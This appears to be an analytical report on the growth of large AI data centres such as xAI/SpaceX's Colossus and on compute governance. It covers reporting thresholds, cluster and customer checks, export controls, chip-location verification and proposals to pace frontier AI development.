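| Statement | Made | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One million GPUs in Memphis by 2026 | Before 2026 | 340,000 at the start of 2026, about 814,000 by late October |
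| Colossus 2 has reached a gigawatt | January 2026 | 239 MW that month |
| 1.5 gigawatts in April | January 2026 | 490 MW in April |
| 550,000 GPUs installed at Colossus 2 | 25 September 2026 | 440,000 in June, about 584,000 by 28 October |
| 220,000 more running the following week | 25 September 2026 | Total of 584,000, not 770,000, by 28 October |

The GPU totals in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for megawatts and H100-equivalents, so they are less certain than a disclosed count. Musk's figure of 550,000 may well have been correct when he gave it, since Epoch AI's estimate at the time dated from June. If xAI had meant a million H100-equivalents, it would have reached its target by June 2026.

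Musk may also have meant power for the whole site, a more generous reading. Epoch AI's latest estimate of that is about 1,680 megawatts, 35% above IT power. Assuming the same ratio earlier, the site passed one gigawatt between April and mid-June and 1.5 gigawatts between mid-June and late October, so the two January claims came true two to six months late. A similar delay would put the doubling between March and July 2027. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore the better guide to early 2027, though it may again be a little low.

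Epoch AI's projections have mostly been accurate a few months ahead. Around June 2026, it projected that Abilene would have about a million H100-equivalents by 1 November, which matches its current estimate for that date. Capacity at New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta is also within about 5% of projections. Meta's Prometheus was projected to reach a million by October but had only 770,000 in late November.

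Forecasts that look further ahead have slipped more. Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier*, which will be settled with Epoch AI's data, gave Fairwater Wisconsin's planned power as 3,328 megawatts by 2027. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed the site at 2,715 megawatts by May 2028.

### From data centres to forecasts of AI progress

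People who forecast AI progress often start from the growth of computing capacity. The seven-month doubling time for the largest site means growth of about 3.3 times a year. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarised Epoch AI's work in May 2026, gives the same doubling time for the world's total AI capacity. The two rates can diverge, because companies can raise the total by adding many medium-sized sites without building a new largest one.

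Site data show whether anyone is building what a trend predicts. If the record kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would have roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-November 2027. As of June, Epoch AI expected the largest site by then to be a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million. That is about two and a half months behind the trend, so the projects under construction broadly support it. Most of Epoch AI's forecasts extend no more than two or three years, because it generally includes only sites where construction has begun.

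A site's capacity also limits how large a training run it can host. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could do 23 such runs each month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 now has about four times the capacity Atlanta had then, enough for about 90 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

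In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, if training runs kept growing at the current pace, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Cedar Rapids would have room for such a run in late 2027 if it opened on schedule, and so would a doubled Colossus 2. But SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with its tenants, which now also include the AI company Reflection, so forecasters who assume the largest run will fill the largest site could be wrong by a wide margin.

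It takes months to train and release a new model on new chips. xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, 168 days after Musk announced that the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus were online. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4, training it for 90 to 100 days and then spending about seven months on further work and testing before releasing it in March 2023. With similar delays, a model trained from scratch on the chips that appeared at Colossus 2 by late October would come out between April and August 2027. The same chips can improve existing products much sooner if their users run inference or post-training on them.

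### What could slow growth in 2027 and after

Power is the most immediate limit in the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement when it bought generating capacity for 2028–29, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The shortfall is more than five times the IT power of Colossus 2.

Analysts disagree about how far developers can bypass the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX's plan for about 13 gigawatts in 2027 is possible, even though builders now often find power for a site only after starting construction. Their firm expects more than 40 gigawatts of data centres with on-site power by 2028. Better Data Center Project counts more than four times as much planned on-site gas generation, plus another 200 gigawatts of planned fossil-fuel plants that would supply the grid and serve other customers too. Developers won't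 build all of these, and many will wait years for turbines, so plans alone are weak evidence that the power shortage will end.

Chips are the main limit in China. Cottier and Bye point out that the country has plenty of energy, but US export controls leave Huawei with slower and less efficient chips. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues are more optimistic about supply for SpaceX, citing signs in June of an additional order for 5 to 10 gigawatts of equipment for 2027.

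Money may become the tighter limit for SpaceX. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as typical, 13 gigawatts would cost about $390 billion, more than nine times the company's annual rental income in September. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the planned capacity to bring in over $300 billion a year, which would make the investment easy to justify. But lenders have to believe that forecast before SpaceX can build, and a fall in demand from one or two large tenants would make them more cautious.

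Local opposition is widespread but has stopped few of the largest projects so far. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. AIAIAI.FYI lists only eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 that are operating or under construction. This comparison understates the effect of opposition, because a project that residents stop before construction usually doesn't enter Epoch AI's data. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so opposition is more likely to affect sites planned for the end of the decade.

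## What large clusters offer to compute governance

Shortages of power, chips or money could slow the growth of clusters without anyone intending it. A government could also use these bottlenecks deliberately. Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the computing power developers need, for example by requiring owners to report large clusters or by restricting chip sales.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for compute governance. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that computing power has four properties that make it easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Outsiders can detect it, because training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that users can be denied access to the chips. The amount can be measured, and only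 a few suppliers make the hardware. The paper rates computing power "high" on all four properties and rates data, algorithms and skilled people no higher than "medium" on any.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially a stolen one. Some harms also don't depend on wide use. One user could spread the design of a dangerous pathogen, and a model could cause damage inside the company that made it, before any release. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent for controlling inputs, since it covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

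### The four properties at Colossus

Colossus is easy to detect in satellite images, but they don't show who uses it. Anthropic probably began using Colossus 1 around the start of June 2026. Epoch AI examined an image from 15 June and found no major change since February apart from some solar panels. It knew about the new tenant only from the companies' announcement. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI has warned that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it". A regulator can therefore use satellite images to decide where to ask questions, but needs records or inspections to learn who is training what.

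Excluding a user is simple in principle, since Nvidia can refuse a sale and an owner can disconnect a customer. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison adds that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A court could also stop a cluster by cutting off its power. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order against the Southaven turbines, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview. None of these measures helps once a finished model has been copied elsewhere.

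A chip count gives a firm upper limit on the computation available for training in a given period. Software can waste most of a chip's speed, as it apparently did at xAI, but it can't exceed the peak. A tenant using all of Colossus 1 for 30 days could perform at most 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit doubles for 8-bit arithmetic, so a rule has to specify the number format.

In 2024, the supply chain for advanced AI chips depended on very few companies. Sastry and colleagues reported that TSMC in Taiwan made most of the world's supply, that only the Dutch company ASML made the machines needed to print the chips, and that Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. Nvidia now has stronger competition from Google's and Amazon's chips, but TSMC manufactures those too. All of Colossus's known GPUs are Nvidia's, so Nvidia's sales records would settle most of the disputes over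 how many it has, but those records wouldn't cover a cluster of Huawei chips.

### The thresholds and who has to obey them

Current laws use computing power mainly to decide which developers must meet extra safety requirements. The requirements apply to a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, but the laws don't forbid the training.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
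|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | Model provider | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Developer | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Developer, and whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

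The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. California requires developers whose models exceed its threshold to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, while California's deadlines depend on severity.

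Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The Institute for Law & AI describes one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, as the result of months of negotiation between a Democrat and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted a bill to override state AI laws. A draft set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a well-funded company with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without any duties. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would close that gap by applying its basic duties as soon as a developer's training passes a compute threshold.

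### How Colossus compares with the thresholds

The 2023 order is the only one of these rules that covered clusters as such. Companies had to report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The first Colossus was almost exactly that size:

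*100,000 H100s × 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s*

The cluster's peak in dense 16-bit arithmetic is 1% below the order's reporting threshold, and about 1,100 more H100s would have closed the gap. But the order didn't specify a number format, and in dense 8-bit arithmetic the same cluster reaches twice the threshold, or four times if sparsity is counted. A company could have argued for the 16-bit reading to avoid reporting, although the order's wording, which included integer operations, hardly supports it.

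For the largest sites, it no longer matters whether the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second is counted in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 at 5.46 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, which is enough to pass in either format. About 40,000 Blackwell GPUs, in fewer than 560 racks, would now reach 10²⁰ in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

The time a cluster needs to reach a training threshold follows from its speed. At the 450 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Salpekar and colleagues measured on 98,304 H100s:

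*10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s) ≈ 226,000 seconds, or 2.6 days*

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten times as long, about 26 days. The table applies the same utilisation to other clusters and assumes that the whole site works on one run without failures.

| Cluster | Peak compared with 10²⁰ FLOP/s (dense 16-bit) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 16,000 H100s | 0.16 times | 16 days | 161 days |
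| Meta's test, 98,304 H100s | 0.97 times | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| Colossus 1 in 2026 | 2.7 times | 23 hours | 9 days |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 15 times | 4 hours | 42 hours |

Hardware failures lengthen these times. At the 80% effective training time that Meta calculated for its fault-tolerant system, its cluster would need a little over three days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 33 days to perform 10²⁶.

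Such speeds affect when a regulator needs to hear about a run. The EU gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after the provider knows that it will. If the two weeks began only when the model met the threshold, Meta's cluster could use more than five times the threshold amount of compute on further training before the notice was due. The second condition is therefore essential. Developers plan runs of this size months ahead, so they can usually give notice before training starts.

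Much smaller clusters can also reach the thresholds if they run for long enough. In 90 days, about 2,900 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, and about 29,000 could perform the 10²⁶ FLOP used in the American thresholds. The EU threshold therefore covers many training runs that need far fewer GPUs than Colossus has, while the American thresholds are closer to the scale of frontier training runs.

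### Reporting clusters and checking customers

A duty to report clusters would be a small burden on owners. SpaceX knows how many GPUs it has, where they are and how much power they use, and it already discloses some of this to investors. The reports would contain dated figures, with legal penalties for getting them wrong, so they would be more reliable than Musk's posts or estimates based on cooling fans. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry that would track individual chips. Manufacturers could supply the first entries, and owners would record each sale or move.

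Reports from owners don't show what customers do with the chips. Governments could require companies that rent out computing to establish who their customers are, as banks already must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of US cloud companies, but it had not finished the rule when the 2023 order was revoked.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further for clusters above the same 10²⁰ threshold. Before renting out enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, an operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down that customer's computing promptly.

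Customers of this size are hard to overlook, since renting Meta's number of GPUs for 26 days would cost about $330 million at the roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX. A smaller training run is easier to miss. At the same rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $33 million, and a customer could split the work among several suppliers, each of which might see nothing unusual. Checks by suppliers therefore work best if someone can combine their reports.

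### Export controls and location checks

Export controls apply before a cluster is built. The United States requires a licence to send certain advanced chips to China and some other countries, and also restricts exports of chipmaking machines. An American owner such as SpaceX can still buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. But rules on shipping hardware don't automatically cover a foreign company that rents the same chips over the internet, so export controls need to be paired with customer checks.

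*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists three bills that Amodei backs. MATCH concerns chipmaking equipment, AI Overwatch would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported chips are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

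A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware and sends it back. The reply proves that the right chip answered, and its travel time limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light in fibre × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. This would be enough to distinguish Memphis from another continent, but not Colossus 1 from Colossus 2.

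The operator would have to let the chips, or a secure device in each server, answer these messages. Many operators keep training clusters off the public internet, so they would need to add a narrow, well-protected connection. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A positive result shows only where the hardware is, not what it is running.

### Proposals to slow development

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help prepare for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI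 supported the work in a company statement (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter does not yet require anything of cluster operators, who would be affected once governments had chosen the tools.

The main worry is that AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds an outline for legislation with five principles.

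The principles apply to developers, so the last column of the table is an inference about what they would mean for a company like SpaceX that owns a developer's chips.

| Principle | What the developer would do | What the cluster's owner might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins | Nothing directly |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models for tests and stop training if the government blocks it | Disconnect a tenant that continued |
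| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the access an employee has | Confirm which machines the tenant controls |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Keep records of use as a check on the tenant's |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back a model whose safeguards lag behind its abilities | Disconnect a tenant that ignored an order |

In September, Amodei considered limiting the computing power used for research into stronger models. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, because they would let developers continue by making a model safer. Under such a system, an agency would use computing power to help decide which developers to examine, and whether training could go ahead would depend on tests of the model.

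Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for limits on superintelligent AI on the same day. Their essay included no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, according to Parekh. Cluster owners would therefore have no new duties under the proposal.

### Why a waiting period is hard to verify

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

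During a 60-day wait, Meta's cluster could still perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the American training thresholds. A regulator would have to know whether a model was writing code to test its own safety or code to train its successor. Both are inference, and they can use the same GPUs in much the same way. The regulator couldn't tell them apart by counting chips or metering electricity, so the rule depends on software records and on people who can check them.

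Anthropic also delayed the next model's pretraining, the main training run, from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the fee Anthropic pays SpaceX was due to rise in December, during the delay, so an outsider who judged the company by the computing it rented would have concluded that it was speeding up.

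Evaluators inside the company could see the delay directly. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and in September he called their presence the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. AI company chiefs signed a White House accord advocating similar steps across the industry. At a rented site, evaluators would need both the tenant's job records and the owner's list of machines, because either could be incomplete.

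### Verification between rival states

States that don't trust each other would want physical evidence as well. They would first have to agree on how many chips each side has, using manufacturers' records and inspections. Location checks or seals could then show whether declared chips had moved. The hardest task would be establishing whether each side was using its chips within the limits on training.

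In a large synchronous training run, replicas exchange large amounts of data at the end of each step, which creates a recognisable pattern. Inspectors can't rely on finding this pattern in the site's electricity use, because filler computation and batteries smooth out the swings for sound engineering reasons. Monitoring devices on the network switches would provide more information, but they could also reveal how a company trains its models. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest methods that would report only whether a job breaks the rules, though some of these still need fundamental research.

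Another idea in their paper is to limit the speed of links between chips, so that a site could serve users but not train a very large model. The limit would have to be very strict to hold up the exchange of gradients between replicas. In Meta's 12-replica ring, this exchange takes about 18 milliseconds at full speed. With links a hundred times slower it would take 1.8 seconds, still less than a tenth of a 20-second step. The limit would mainly obstruct the traffic inside each replica, where thousands of GPUs exchange data many times per step. It would also slow some inference, because serving the largest models also requires spreading them over many chips.

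The United States and China have not agreed on anything close to this. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline could require a developer or a cluster's owner to tell its own government about a serious incident, but it would not require anyone to declare chips, accept inspectors or limit a training run.

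### Should the owner or the tenant be responsible?

SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1, and Anthropic uses them. CSIS finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors. The EU's thresholds likewise apply to the provider of a model. Anthropic therefore has to report on a model it trains at Colossus, but SpaceX has no duty under these laws merely because it rents out the chips. SpaceX does have duties for Grok if Grok's training exceeds the thresholds.

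The 2023 order, by contrast, would have required SpaceX, which had acquired the cluster, to report it, and a tenant with exclusive use might also have counted as possessing it. SpaceX would also have to carry out customer checks. According to Cleanview, SpaceX's S-1 calls the Anthropic contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which makes it hard to argue that SpaceX is only a landlord.

US officials have also given orders directly to a developer. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, reports that in mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Anthropic was the obvious company to order because it controls who can use its models, whichever supplier's chips they run on, while the owner of one site could have stopped only the copies running there.

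Each company has information the other lacks. SpaceX can count the chips, identify the tenant and switch off the machines. Anthropic knows what it trained, how much computing that took and what the model can do. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so only it can add up the computing used in a training run spread over several suppliers.

Capacity alone would be a poor reason to hold an owner responsible for a frontier training run. Colossus 1 could in theory pass 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four days at its dense 16-bit peak, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses it for inference. A rule that presumed training from capacity would repeatedly flag the site while it was running inference.

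It would be best for the owner to report the cluster and check the customer, and for the developer to report on its models. Regulators could then compare the chip-hours a developer claims with those its suppliers billed. The owner should be required to disconnect a tenant only after an official order. SpaceX, for example, competes with its tenant Anthropic through Grok, and a general duty to police tenants would give it a reason to study a rival's work.

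### Objections to compute governance

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Meta's cluster could then train it in three days instead of 26, and the model would fall well below the American thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore can't keep dangerous abilities out of reach forever. Regulators can still use it to identify the leading developers, who use the savings to train stronger models, and to learn about new abilities before other developers can reach them with less computing. Lawmakers can also revise the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California requires an annual review of its definitions.

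Specialised models are harder to cover. A model trained on biological data might be dangerous with far less training compute than a general chatbot needs, and the 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for such models. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of compute need other safeguards. Lowering the general threshold to catch them all would burden thousands of harmless projects.

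Developers now also do a great deal of computing after pretraining. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which answers part of this objection. It doesn't count the computing a finished model uses when it works on a problem for hours, even though this can make the model much more capable. Cluster reports would at least show which companies have enough chips to run very large numbers of AI agents, but not whether those agents were doing AI research, the use that Amodei's waiting period is meant to restrict.

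Any rule based on a single location works less well when a training run is spread over several sites. Meta's 98,304 GPUs were in four buildings, or about 24,600 in each if divided evenly. One building would reach only a quarter of the 2023 order's cluster threshold in dense 16-bit arithmetic, while all four together would almost reach it. Epoch AI would treat such neighbouring buildings as one data centre, but a lawyer might not. The laws now in force or about to take effect avoid this problem by counting all the computing used for a model, wherever it happens. Regulators would still need honest reports from the developer, or enough suppliers' records to check them.

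The objection about power is the hardest to answer with a better threshold. Parekh describes Amodei's proposals as close to a "license to train". Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than newcomers, and an official who can block a training run could favour one company or punish another. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using advance controls only for risks that justify them, and building in legal safeguards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

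Musk already claims the right to withdraw computing from a competitor at his own discretion, so leaving clusters unregulated doesn't remove that power. Public rules with a right of appeal would be better, but a government can also have a stake in the cluster it regulates. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the turbine case partly because the Pentagon valued Grok. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, which would make it harder for one company or government to decide alone.
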